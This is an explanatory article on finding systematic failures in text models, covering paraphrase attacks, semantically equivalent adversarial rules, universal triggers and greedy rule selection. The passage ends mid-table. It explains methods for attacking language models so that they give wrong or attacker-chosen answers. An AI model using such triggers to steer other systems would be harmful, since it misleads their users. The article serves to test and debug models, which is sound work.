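# Searching for systematic failure rules in text models with paraphrases, replacement rules and universal triggers

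## What is a systematic failure rule in a text model?

A systematic failure rule specifies a text edit that makes a language-processing model err at a measurable rate, and the inputs the edit applies to. One of the simplest rules adds a second question mark to the end of a question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, tested it on a model that answers questions about a paragraph of text. The edit turned 202 of the model's correct answers, about 3% of them, into wrong ones. For example, the model answered "How long is the Rhine?" with "1,230 km" but "How long is the Rhine??" with "more than 1,050,000".

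Rules of this kind come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. By 2017, NLP models were scoring well on standard tests. On one reading test, the best system scored 84.7 out of 100, compared with 91.2 for people. But Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that such systems understood much of what they read, and found that adding a single irrelevant sentence lowered the score of every model they tried. From about 2018, other researchers automated the search for weaknesses. Their programs try many edits, keep the ones that cause a model to make errors, and look for what those edits have in common. Some programs return search-and-replace rules like the one above. Others return a trigger, a fixed string of words that pushes a model towards a chosen output regardless of the text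 it is added to.

### Scores, single examples and rules

The usual measure of a model is its accuracy on held-out data, which developers keep back from training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to distrust this measure. Held-out examples often contain the same biases as the training examples, so accuracy can overstate how well the model performs, and a single figure does not show where the model goes wrong. The paper's method, CheckList, runs a model on batches of simple sentences that each test one skill, and reports a failure rate for each batch. The paper applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that many NLP systems of the time built on. BERT was 92.7% accurate at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and RoBERTa was 94.8% accurate. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8%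 of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%, a difference that a developer could not have predicted from their accuracies.

An adversarial example is more specific. It is an input that someone has altered so that the model gives a wrong answer even though the right answer has not changed. The Rhine question with its extra mark is one. It proves that a fault exists, but the error could be a fluke. The model may have been nearly undecided between two numbers in the paragraph, in which case any disturbance would have changed its answer. A developer cannot tell from one such case which other questions are at risk, or whether the fault is common enough to be worth repairing.

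A failure rule supplies both pieces of information. It is also mechanical, so a developer can apply it to new data, another model, or the training set. A rule tests only how the model responds to one kind of edit, so a model that resists every known rule may still perform its task badly.

The "invariance tests" in CheckList, in which the tester makes a change that should not affect the prediction, come close to failure rules. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, Google's commercial sentiment service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. A person had to think of this kind of edit, whereas in an automatic search the program proposes it and people judge afterwards, if at all, whether the result is a fair test.

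### The parts of a rule

A complete rule consists of a condition, an edit, an error and a rate. Ribeiro and colleagues write a rule as a → c, which replaces the first occurrence of the string a in a text with c. The presence of a is the condition and the replacement is the edit. Almost every question meets the condition of the rule ? → ??. A second rule for the same model has a much narrower condition: it contracts "is" to "'s" after a question word such as "what" or "who". It made 70 correct answers (1%) wrong.

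In these studies, a "wrong" answer normally means one that differs from the answer in the dataset, and such an answer is usually, but not always, incorrect. In one of those 70 cases, the model was asked "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" and answered "chum salmon", but after "What is" was contracted to "What's", it answered "keta". This was counted as a mistake, although *Oncorhynchus keta* is the Latin name of the chum salmon and a biologist might accept the second answer.

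The most common measure of the rate is the flip rate, the share of previously correct predictions that become wrong after an edit. Ribeiro and colleagues divide by all the model's correct predictions on their validation data, including those for inputs that don't meet the rule's condition. Suppose a model answers 5,000 questions correctly, and a rule matches 100 of them and makes the model answer 50 of those wrong. The flip rate is 1%, although the model fails on half of the questions the rule matches. A low flip rate can therefore come from a rare condition with a severe effect or a common condition with a mild one, and a developer would treat those two cases differently.

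Work on triggers more often uses the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its stated aim. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried to make a question-answering model return a phrase they had planted in the text, such as "january 2014" for questions beginning with "when". They counted a success only if the model returned exactly that phrase. An attack that made the model return a different wrong date would raise the flip rate but not the attack success rate.

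Image researchers use a third measure, the fooling ratio, which *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines as the percentage of samples whose prediction changes. It includes samples the model had already misclassified, so a fooling ratio of 50% is not equivalent to a flip rate of 50%.

### Three tasks

Most of the experiments on failure rules concern three tasks, with one dataset prominent in each.

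Sentiment analysis is the task of judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor" is negative, despite its many pleasant words. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which holds 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Three people rated each of the 215,154 phrases within those sentences on a slider from very negative to very positive. Wallace and colleagues used a version with only two labels, positive and negative.

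In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 such pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

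That procedure let the writers' habits into the data. If people use the same few words whenever they need a false sentence, a model can learn those words instead of the reasoning. Researchers call such an accidental link between wording and label a dataset artefact. The labels are also human judgements, and people sometimes disagreed. Bowman and colleagues collected four more judgements per pair for a tenth of the corpus. All five people agreed on only 58% of those pairs, and for 2% no label received three of the five votes.

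In extractive question answering, often called reading comprehension, the model receives a passage and a question and must mark the stretch of the passage that answers the question. For example, if the passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity", the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and were told to use their own words and avoid phrases from the passage. An answer can be scored by exact match, which is all or nothing, or by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

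### What a model reads, and what a searcher can see

A text model computes with numbers, so a program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Socher and colleagues store the embeddings for a vocabulary of |V| words, with d numbers per word, in a table of d rows and |V| columns. Their table starts out random, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the model. This suggests how a trivial edit could matter. To a model that reads whole words, "color" and "colour" are two separate columns, and only the training data can make their embeddings similar. If the data came from Americans, the embedding for "colour" may have had little training.

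White-box access means being able to read the model's gradients. A gradient shows how much, and in which direction, the model's error would change if each number that enters the calculation rose slightly. A search program can use this to estimate which replacement token would increase the error most, without running the model on every candidate. With black-box access, the searcher can only submit texts and read the outputs. Sometimes these include the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, and sometimes only the answer.

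The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines the terms more strictly. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it. "Gray-box" cases fall in between. Access has shaped the search methods. The double question mark came from a black-box search, which works even on a commercial service. The search of Wallace and colleagues needs gradients from at least one model, but anyone can then try the resulting trigger on other models.

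### Three meanings of "universal"

Papers on this subject call their edits universal, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In the strictest usage, a universal edit works on any input. The triggers of Wallace and colleagues are universal in this sense, because the same few tokens go in front of or behind every text in a dataset. The idea came from image recognition, where Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would make a classifier mislabel almost any photograph. Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x. They wanted a pattern v that satisfies two conditions:

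- its size stays within a limit, ‖v‖ ≤ ξ;
- for a randomly drawn image, the probability that k(x + v) differs from k(x) is at least 1 − δ.

Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest further change that would do so, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result back to the size limit if necessary. It repeats the pass until the pattern changes the labels of the desired share of the images. With a pattern that altered no pixel value by more than 10, on images whose largest values were around 250, the method changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. So "any input" means "most inputs" in practice, and δ is the share of exceptions the researcher allows.

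Ribeiro and colleagues also call their replacement rules universal, but each rule applies only to text that matches its condition. For example, they found the rule color → colour on a model that answers questions about pictures. The rule is universal roughly in the sense that it applies to every question containing the word "color", but it leaves other questions unchanged.

The last meaning of "universal" concerns models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because a pattern computed for one network often fooled others too. This effect, called transfer, varied a lot. The pattern for VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that network's labels and between 53.6% and 73.5% on five other networks. The pattern for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of its own network's labels but no more than 46.2% on any other. Universality across inputs therefore does not imply universality across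 models. A string that misleads one model on nearly every text may have little effect on another, while a spelling change that affects one question in fifty could mislead every model whose training data came from the same source.

### Why text is harder than images

A change of 10 in a pixel value is nearly invisible, so an image researcher can assume that the correct label stays the same. Text has no equivalent small change, because tokens are discrete and a slightly altered embedding generally does not match any word. Even a one-word edit can change the correct answer. If a researcher inserts "not" into a film review and the model's prediction flips, that change is correct. Jia and Liang give the example of "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which look alike but state different facts.

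From this, Jia and Liang distinguished two opposite faults. Oversensitivity is changing the answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and both the double question mark and the image patterns expose it. A model is overstable if it keeps the same answer even when the meaning changes. Paraphrasing the input would have been the direct analogue of the image attacks, but they judged accurate automatic paraphrase too difficult and tested for overstability instead.

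Their method appended one sentence to the passage and left the question unchanged. To write the sentence, a program replaced words in a copy of the question with antonyms and similar names, made up a fake answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement using about fifty hand-written grammar rules. Crowdworkers then fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. For a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

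Jia and Liang's added sentences lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models on SQuAD from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of the failures of the four models they studied most closely, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. The attack tried several sentences per question and kept the most damaging, which also understates human performance. With one randomly chosen sentence per question, human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of one model's failures and found only one in which the added sentence actually interfered with the correct answer.

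Training a model on such sentences raised its score under the attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the score dropped to 39.2. The model had apparently learned only to ignore the last sentence of a passage and to reject the usual fake answers.

Each of these distracting sentences fitted only one question. The method for producing them was general, but no one could express the results as a single edit with a condition attached, and the method suited only tasks that come with a passage to add to. Rewording the input itself would apply to any text model, but it requires some way to judge semantic equivalence, or whether two texts mean the same for the task.

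## How do paraphrase attacks find inputs that change a model's answer?

A paraphrase attack rewords an input in several ways, runs the model on each version, and keeps any version that changes the answer but not the meaning. The attacker therefore needs a source of paraphrases and a test of whether they preserve the meaning. Within a year of Jia and Liang's paper, two groups were getting usable paraphrases from machine translation.

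### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating a sentence into another language and back again. The wording often changes because one language makes distinctions that the other doesn't. French has one word, "couleur", for both "color" and "colour", so a sentence with the American spelling can come back with the British one. This can also cause errors. "Son film" can mean "his film" or "her film", and a program that translates the phrase without context may choose the wrong one.

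Parallel corpora, the collections of translated sentences used to train translation systems, make it easier to produce paraphrases in bulk. Each entry already pairs an English sentence with a foreign one, so a program only has to translate the foreign sentence into English and pair the result with the original. *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext* (2017) describes this method for Czech, French and German, and gives examples of both good and erroneous paraphrases.

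Ribeiro and colleagues paraphrased particular questions by translating them from English into other languages and back. They trained translation models between English and Portuguese on 2 million sentence pairs, and between English and French on 1 million. Their program translates a sentence x into both languages, then combines the two return translations to give each candidate paraphrase x′ a probability P(x′|x). This probability depends on fluency as well as meaning, because a translation model also learns which English sentences are plausible. Scores that compare embeddings do not explicitly penalise unnatural sentences.

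### Semantically equivalent adversaries

Ribeiro and colleagues call a successful paraphrase a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA. Write f(x) for the model's answer to x, and let SemEq(x, x′) be 1 if the two texts mean the same and 0 if they do not. Then

SEA(x, x′) = 1[SemEq(x, x′) ∧ f(x) ≠ f(x′)]

The right-hand side equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The definition does not mention the correct answer, so a paraphrase that corrects the model's mistake would also qualify. Ribeiro and colleagues started only from inputs the model answered correctly, so every SEA in their experiments caused an error.

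One example uses a paragraph about publicity that led to "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". The model gave that phrase when asked "What has been the result of this publicity?" but answered only "teacher misconduct" when the question began with "What's". An earlier attack, which alters single characters, produced the same wrong answer by changing "has" to "haL". That edit garbles the question, whereas people often write "What's".

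The definition still needs a way to compute SemEq. A fixed cut-off on P(x′|x) would not work, because the probabilities of all the possible outputs for a sentence must add up to 1. Suppose one question has ten equally good paraphrases that share a probability of 0.5, so that each receives 0.05. Another question has a single good paraphrase, which receives the whole 0.5. The paraphrases are equally good, but their probabilities differ by a factor of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the round trip returns the original sentence unchanged:

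S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

When a sentence has many good paraphrases, probability is spread across them and the original sentence also receives less, so the ratio largely corrects for the number of paraphrases. The minimum caps the score at 1 when a paraphrase is more probable than the original. If P(x′|x) is 0.002 and P(x|x) is 0.05, the score is 0.04, meaning the round trip is 25 times as likely to return the original as this paraphrase.

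To set the minimum score, the researchers asked crowdworkers whether candidate paraphrases meant the same as the originals. They then chose 0.0008, the threshold that best separated the accepted paraphrases from the rejected ones. The paraphrase in the example scores fifty times the threshold. The threshold is lenient in absolute terms, since it admits paraphrases up to 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence. It is also an estimate, and any such threshold will let through some paraphrases that a person would reject.

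### The search on one question

A model that answers questions about pictures was asked "What color is the tray?" and correctly answered "Pink". To attack this answer, the program generates paraphrases by beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the most probable beginnings at each step. It submits the paraphrases to the model from highest semantic score to lowest, and stops when the answer changes or the score falls below the threshold.

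Here the closest paraphrase, "What colour is the tray?", changed the model's answer to "Green". The program can stop there if the aim is to find the best adversary for this question, or it can continue and collect several, which are more useful for finding a general rule. The model also answered "Green" to the next three paraphrases, "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?". Ribeiro and colleagues accept "Which color is the tray?" as equivalent. They consider "What color is it?" close enough to be useful, although it no longer names the tray, and reject "How color is tray?" as ungrammatical.

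This black-box search uses the tested model's answers only to decide when to stop. The translation models generate the same paraphrases whichever model is being tested, and the search cannot find faults that appear only with wordings they never generate.

### Paraphrases with a chosen structure

Back-translation also tends to keep the grammar of the original sentence. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduces the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), which lets the user choose the grammar instead. SCPN takes a sentence and a target structure, and is designed to paraphrase the sentence in that structure.

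Its training data came from *ParaNMT-50M* (2017), a collection of more than 50 million paraphrase pairs. Each pair consists of an English sentence from the Czech–English corpus CzEng and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart into English. The builders chose CzEng because it was the largest of the four collections used to train the translation system and had the most varied sentence structures, not for any linguistic reason to prefer Czech.

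Nobody could label 50 million pairs by hand with the grammatical change in each, so Iyyer and colleagues ran an automatic parser on both sentences of every pair. The parser divides a sentence into nested phrases. For "She drove home." it produces

(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))

This parse describes a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) containing a pronoun, a verb phrase (VP) containing a past-tense verb and a noun, and a full stop. A full parse can run to hundreds of symbols, too many for a user to write out, so the researchers defined a template as the top two levels of the parse, here S → NP VP.

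The paraphraser learned to produce the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the second sentence's parse. It also trained on the pairs in reverse, to offset biases from the translation system. It generates each word from the previous word, a weighted summary of the source sentence and a weighted summary of the target parse. The weights change from word to word, so the parse summary can emphasize the part that the output has reached.

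When Iyyer and colleagues gave the paraphraser templates instead of full parses, the paraphraser often lost the meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences. They solved this by adding a second network, the parse generator, which expands a template into a full parse that suits the input sentence. The paraphraser then follows that parse. A filter discards paraphrases whose word-sequence overlap with the original is below 0.5 or whose embedding similarity to it is below 0.7.

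For example, given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" and a template that begins with a subordinate clause, SCPN produced "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". With an unsuitable template, it turned the same sentence into "look at the time the thief comes".

### How often the attack succeeded

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two simple networks of the same type, which read a sentence word by word in both directions. One classified film-review sentences from SST as positive or negative. The other performed natural language inference on SICK, a dataset of short, simple sentence pairs, and the researchers paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair. They generated paraphrases from ten templates, sampled at random from the twenty most common in the training data, and compared them with the ten most probable back-translations through Czech. They counted an example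 as broken if the model classified the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly.

| Dataset | Broken by SCPN | Broken by back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 41.8% | 20.2% |
| SICK | 33.8% | 20.4% |

These figures count an example as broken if any of up to ten paraphrases made the model fail, so they overstate the effect of a single edit. If ten independent paraphrases each had a 5% chance of causing an error, 40% of examples would break. The comparison between the two methods is fairer because both had ten attempts. Some of the breaks were not model errors, because crowdworkers found that more than a fifth of SCPN's adversarial examples no longer had the original label.

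The two methods also made different kinds of edit. SCPN mostly rearranged sentences, as when "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Back-translation mostly replaced words. It turned "far more pleasurable" into "much more enjoyable", and in another review it changed "ruthlessness" to "recklessness", which changed the meaning. In a separate test, 28.7% of back-translations had exactly the same template as their source sentence. When Iyyer and colleagues trained SCPN without the target parse, 38.6% of its outputs did, so the variety in structure came from the parse, not the network's design.

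A template might serve as a failure rule. If moving a prepositional phrase to the front of a review often made the classifier fail, a developer could apply that edit to other reviews and measure its flip rate. But Iyyer and colleagues did not report how many failures each template caused or try to derive rules from the templates. They said choosing templates was not a major focus of the paper, and suggested that later systems might use the attacked model's responses to guide the choice.

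Counting failures per template would not have been enough to show that sentence structure caused them, because SCPN's paraphrases did not always match the requested template. The parse generator matched it 99.9% of the time, but the finished sentence did so only 51.6% of the time. Exact matching is a strict test, and many of the misses differed by a single phrase. SCPN also changed words and sometimes dropped them. One paraphrase of a favourable review lost the opening words "moody, heartbreaking". An error after such a rewrite could be due to the new structure, the new words or the missing ones.

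### Which kinds of paraphrase cause errors?

Later researchers sorted paraphrases by type, mostly in tests of large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) applied 26 types of change to the instructions for 120 tasks and tested five models on the results. Rewording the instructions helped about as much as it hurt, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%. The effect of each type also depended on the model. Changes to word forms, such as using a different modal verb, improved one model's summarisation by 23.6% and worsened another's by 16.4%.

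*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) discusses an experiment of the same size and design and reports that no single type of paraphrase improved accuracy consistently across tasks. It also notes that the paraphrasing program sometimes produced a different type from the one requested, which also happened with SCPN.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of synonym replacement and grammatical rewriting on 23 LLMs. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points and grammatical changes by 1.64. They concluded that the models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammatical structure.

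Part of the larger drop, which came from the synonym program, probably reflects harder questions. In the paper's own example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. The program changed this to "Ladder of necessities", and changed the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Someone who had studied psychology might hesitate over the new version too. On SQuAD, where the program had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, the gap nearly disappeared, with synonyms lowering F1 by 3.38 points and grammatical changes by 2.72. The synonym program also changed more of the text, because it reworded whole items while the grammatical one altered only main clauses that met certain conditions.

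The grammatical edits come closest to failure rules because each has a stated condition for when it applies. Kostić and colleagues list eight such transformations. For example, their program turns an active sentence into a passive one only if the sentence has a subject and a direct object, the subject is not "it" and the main verb is not "have". However, the researchers chose at random among the transformations that applied and reported one average for all of them. Structural paraphrases did more damage in the SCPN results, but this does not contradict Kostić and colleagues' ranking, because Iyyer and colleagues tested much older models, counted the worst of ten attempts and used a paraphraser that sometimes lost content.

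In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested question-answering systems that search Wikipedia when the model appears to need it. They rewrote each question in six ways: informal, hard to read, as a statement, as a command, with spelling errors and with grammatical errors. Spelling errors caused the largest drop in accuracy. For one model, they lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6% on questions that require several facts. Commands such as "Name the child of the director" changed the answers least.

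The misspellings were severe, however. "Who is the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri" became "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri", which many people would have to read twice. Misspelled words also make keyword search less reliable, so the errors may have come from the search engine rather than the language model. Keyword matching cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell from 59.2% to 45.8% when Jang and colleagues used a search method based on embeddings.

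A sentence pattern can cause errors if a model has learned to associate it with a particular subject. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* by training models on several kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's genre. Each kind always appeared in its own sequence of parts of speech. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern and 40% in a pattern borrowed from another kind of fact. It still scored 93% when the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, so its answers depended little on what the sentence meant.

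The rule this result suggests is to rephrase an input in a pattern that training has tied to a different subject. But the researchers had created that association themselves, and evidence from models they had not altered was mixed. On one test of tweet sentiment, using patterns from other subjects lowered the accuracy of the released OLMo-2-7B model from 85% to 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy stayed at 33%.

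These comparisons depend on which changes the researcher counts. The SCPN experiment recorded correct answers that became wrong, but not wrong answers that became correct. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 13 models, using paraphrases that were not designed to cause errors. The researchers accepted a paraphrase only if an LLM judged it equivalent and a separate inference model found that the original and the paraphrase each entailed the other. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% with its most common result across the different wordings. Yet the two results differed for 13.9% of the questions, so the losses and gains had almost cancelled out. A paraphrase type that produces many flips may therefore be adding noise, and only an excess of losses over gains shows that the new wording is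 harder for the model.

The most direct attempt to learn which paraphrases cause errors is that of Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*. They used the attacked model's responses to guide the search, much as Iyyer and colleagues had suggested. Their paraphraser is itself a small language model, which they trained by trial and error in two stages:

- In the first stage, it earned a reward for paraphrases that kept the meaning, as judged by another LLM, and that differed from its other attempts.
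- In the second stage, it earned a reward only if the paraphrase also made a question-answering model give a wrong or inexact answer.

The trained paraphraser caused errors in models it had never trained against. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, one paraphrase per question made GPT-5 fail on 9.9% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. With five paraphrases per question, at least one caused a failure on 26.0% of them. If the failures had been independent, this would have been about 41%, so some questions must have been more prone to failure than others across paraphrases.

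Yu and colleagues then used a smaller model's answers to look for features that separated the harmful paraphrases from the harmless ones. On average, the harmful paraphrases were slightly longer and more grammatically complex, but the two groups overlapped too heavily for either difference to predict a failure. The researchers found it difficult to characterise what their paraphraser had learned, and they leave open which properties of a wording make a model fail.

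## How are individual failures generalised into replacement rules?

A paraphrase attack on a whole dataset can return more semantically equivalent adversaries than anyone has time to read. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which turns single failures into a short list of search-and-replace rules. They call each of these a semantically equivalent adversarial rule, or SEAR. The whole procedure has five steps:

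1. For every input that the model answers correctly, generate paraphrases that pass the threshold for semantic equivalence, and keep the ones that change the answer.
2. Turn each of these SEAs into several candidate rules, and add them to a common pool.
3. Remove the rules that too often change the meaning of a text.
4. From the rest, choose a small set that causes many different failures.
5. Show the set to a person, who rejects any rule that does not expose a real bug.

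The size of the set is a budget, B, which stands for the number of rules that a person is willing to look at.

### From one edit to a pool of candidates

Suppose a model answers "What color is it?" correctly but gives a different answer to "Which color is it?". The program first finds the shortest unbroken run of words that it must replace to turn the original into the paraphrase. Here that is one word, so the first candidate rule is What → Which.

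That rule applies to every question containing "What", including many in which "Which" makes no sense. The program therefore also proposes versions that include the word before the edit, the word after it, or both. "What" is the first word of this question, so the only new candidate is What color → Which color. This rule is safe, but it can only find failures in questions about colour.

To get rules of intermediate breadth, the program replaces some words with part-of-speech tags, which are grammatical labels assigned by an automatic tagger. Some tags are coarse, such as NOUN, VERB and ADV (adverb). Others are finer, such as WP for the question pronouns "what", "who" and "whom", VBZ for present-tense verbs such as "is" and "has", and VBD for past-tense verbs. Each word on the left of the arrow can appear as itself, as its coarse tag or as its fine tag, so a two-word string has up to nine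 versions. For the colour question, the candidates include What NOUN → Which NOUN and WP color → Which color. A tag can appear on the right only if it matches one on the left, and the program then copies the original word across.

Part-of-speech tags allow failures on unrelated questions to support the same rule. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues' slides, a model that answers questions about pictures responds "STOP" to "What type of road sign is shown?" but "Do not Enter" when "Which" replaces "What". Word for word, this failure gives the rule What type → Which type, which doesn't cover a similar failure on a question about colour. Once the program tags the nouns, both failures give What NOUN → Which NOUN.

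People do not always think to generalise from specific words to part-of-speech tags. Ribeiro (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, describes an expert who was asked to find rules by hand and wrote six for contractions, including "What is" → "What's" and "Why is" → "Why's". Two rules with tags would have covered all six: WP is → WP's for "what" and "who", and ADV is → ADV's for "how", "where", "when" and "why".

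### Removing rules that change the meaning

A candidate comes from one successful paraphrase, and the same edit may ruin other sentences. The program therefore applies each rule r to the inputs that match it. Writing r(x) for the rewritten version of x, it keeps the rule only if

E[SemEq(x, r(x))] ≥ 1 − δ

E stands for the average, so the left-hand side is the share of rewritten inputs that pass the semantic threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.1, which requires at least 90% to pass.

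The rule What → Which fails this test. It works on "What color is it?", but it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" and "What was I thinking?" into "Which was I thinking?". The rule What NOUN → Which NOUN doesn't change those questions because no noun follows "What". When a noun does follow, "which" usually fits, so this rule remains a candidate.

A 90% requirement still allows some bad rewrites. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues report the rule What VBZ → What's, which they found on a reading-comprehension model. It correctly contracts "What is" and "What has", but applied literally it also turns "What causes precipitation to fall?" into "What's precipitation to fall?". Such a rule can pass if these cases make up no more than a tenth of its matches. They don't count in the rule's favour in the next step, which counts only equivalent rewrites. But a flip requires only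 that a correct answer becomes wrong, so some of the published flips could come from garbled questions.

### Choosing a small set

The filter can leave many rules that overlap. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a set that causes failures on as many inputs as possible, with rewrites that stay close to the original meaning and without showing the user the same fault twice. They combined these aims in one objective. Among all sets R of at most B rules, the program looks for the one that maximises

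Σ_{x∈X} max_{r∈R} S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

X is the set of inputs that the model answers correctly. For one input and one rule, SEA is 1 if the rewritten text is equivalent and changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying SEA by the semantic score S makes closer paraphrases count more. For each input, the formula takes the largest product from any rule in the set, then sums these products over all inputs.

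The formula penalises repetition by taking the best result among the rules instead of the total. For example, What color → Which color and What NOUN → Which NOUN both turn "What color is it?" into the same text. Once the set contains the broader rule, selecting the narrower one as well does not increase the formula's value. It would if the formula added up the results of all the rules.

The score also strongly affects which rules the program selects. It ranges from the threshold of 0.0008 to 1, so a single failure with a score of 0.8 counts as much as a thousand at the threshold. The program may therefore select a rule that produces few failures with close paraphrases over one that produces many with loose paraphrases.

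Checking every possible set is impractical. With 1,000 candidates and a limit of 20 rules, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known fast method solves every case exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues instead used a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and, in each round, adds the rule that raises the total most.

### Why the greedy choice works

A greedy algorithm can go badly wrong on some problems, because an early choice may block a better combination. It performs well here because the objective is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns: the more rules the set already contains, the less a further rule can add. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, illustrate the idea with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. A new sensor adds less area when the existing ones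 already cover part of its disc. In symbols, a function f is submodular if, whenever the set A is part of a larger set C and r is in neither,

f(A ∪ {r}) − f(A) ≥ f(C ∪ {r}) − f(C)

Suppose a new rule scores 0.8 on some question. If no rule in the set affects that question, adding the new rule gains 0.8. If the best existing score is 0.5, the gain is 0.3, and if it is 0.9, the gain is zero. Enlarging the set never lowers the best existing score, so it never increases the gain from the new rule. Dutta and colleagues give the same argument for a standard problem in which a planner chooses where to open facilities and each client uses the best one available. The two formulas have the same form, with inputs in place of clients and rules in place of facilities.

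The objective is also monotone, because adding a rule never lowers the total. For a function with both properties that starts at zero, the greedy algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible total.

The proof compares the greedy set with the best set of B rules. At any point, there is a gap between the current total and the best possible one. Adding all B rules of the best set to the current set would close the whole gap. Because of diminishing returns, the gains those rules would bring if added separately must sum to at least the gap, so at least one of them would close 1/B of it on its own. The greedy algorithm picks the rule with the largest gain, so it does at least as well. Each round therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/B of the previous gap, and after B rounds the remaining share is at most

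(1 − 1/B)^B

This is always below 1/e, or about 37%. For small budgets the guarantee is better than 63%. With a budget of two, at most a quarter of the gap remains, so the greedy set achieves at least 75% of the best total. With a budget of 20, it achieves at least about 64%.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best possible total for every problem of this type. The guarantee covers only the rules in the pool, and only the total as measured by the semantic score.

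### A worked example with a budget of two

Suppose three rules have passed the filter, there are four inputs, and the user will look at two rules. Each number below is the semantic score of a rewrite that changes the model's answer. A zero means the rule causes no failure on that input.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Total alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Rule 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
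| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

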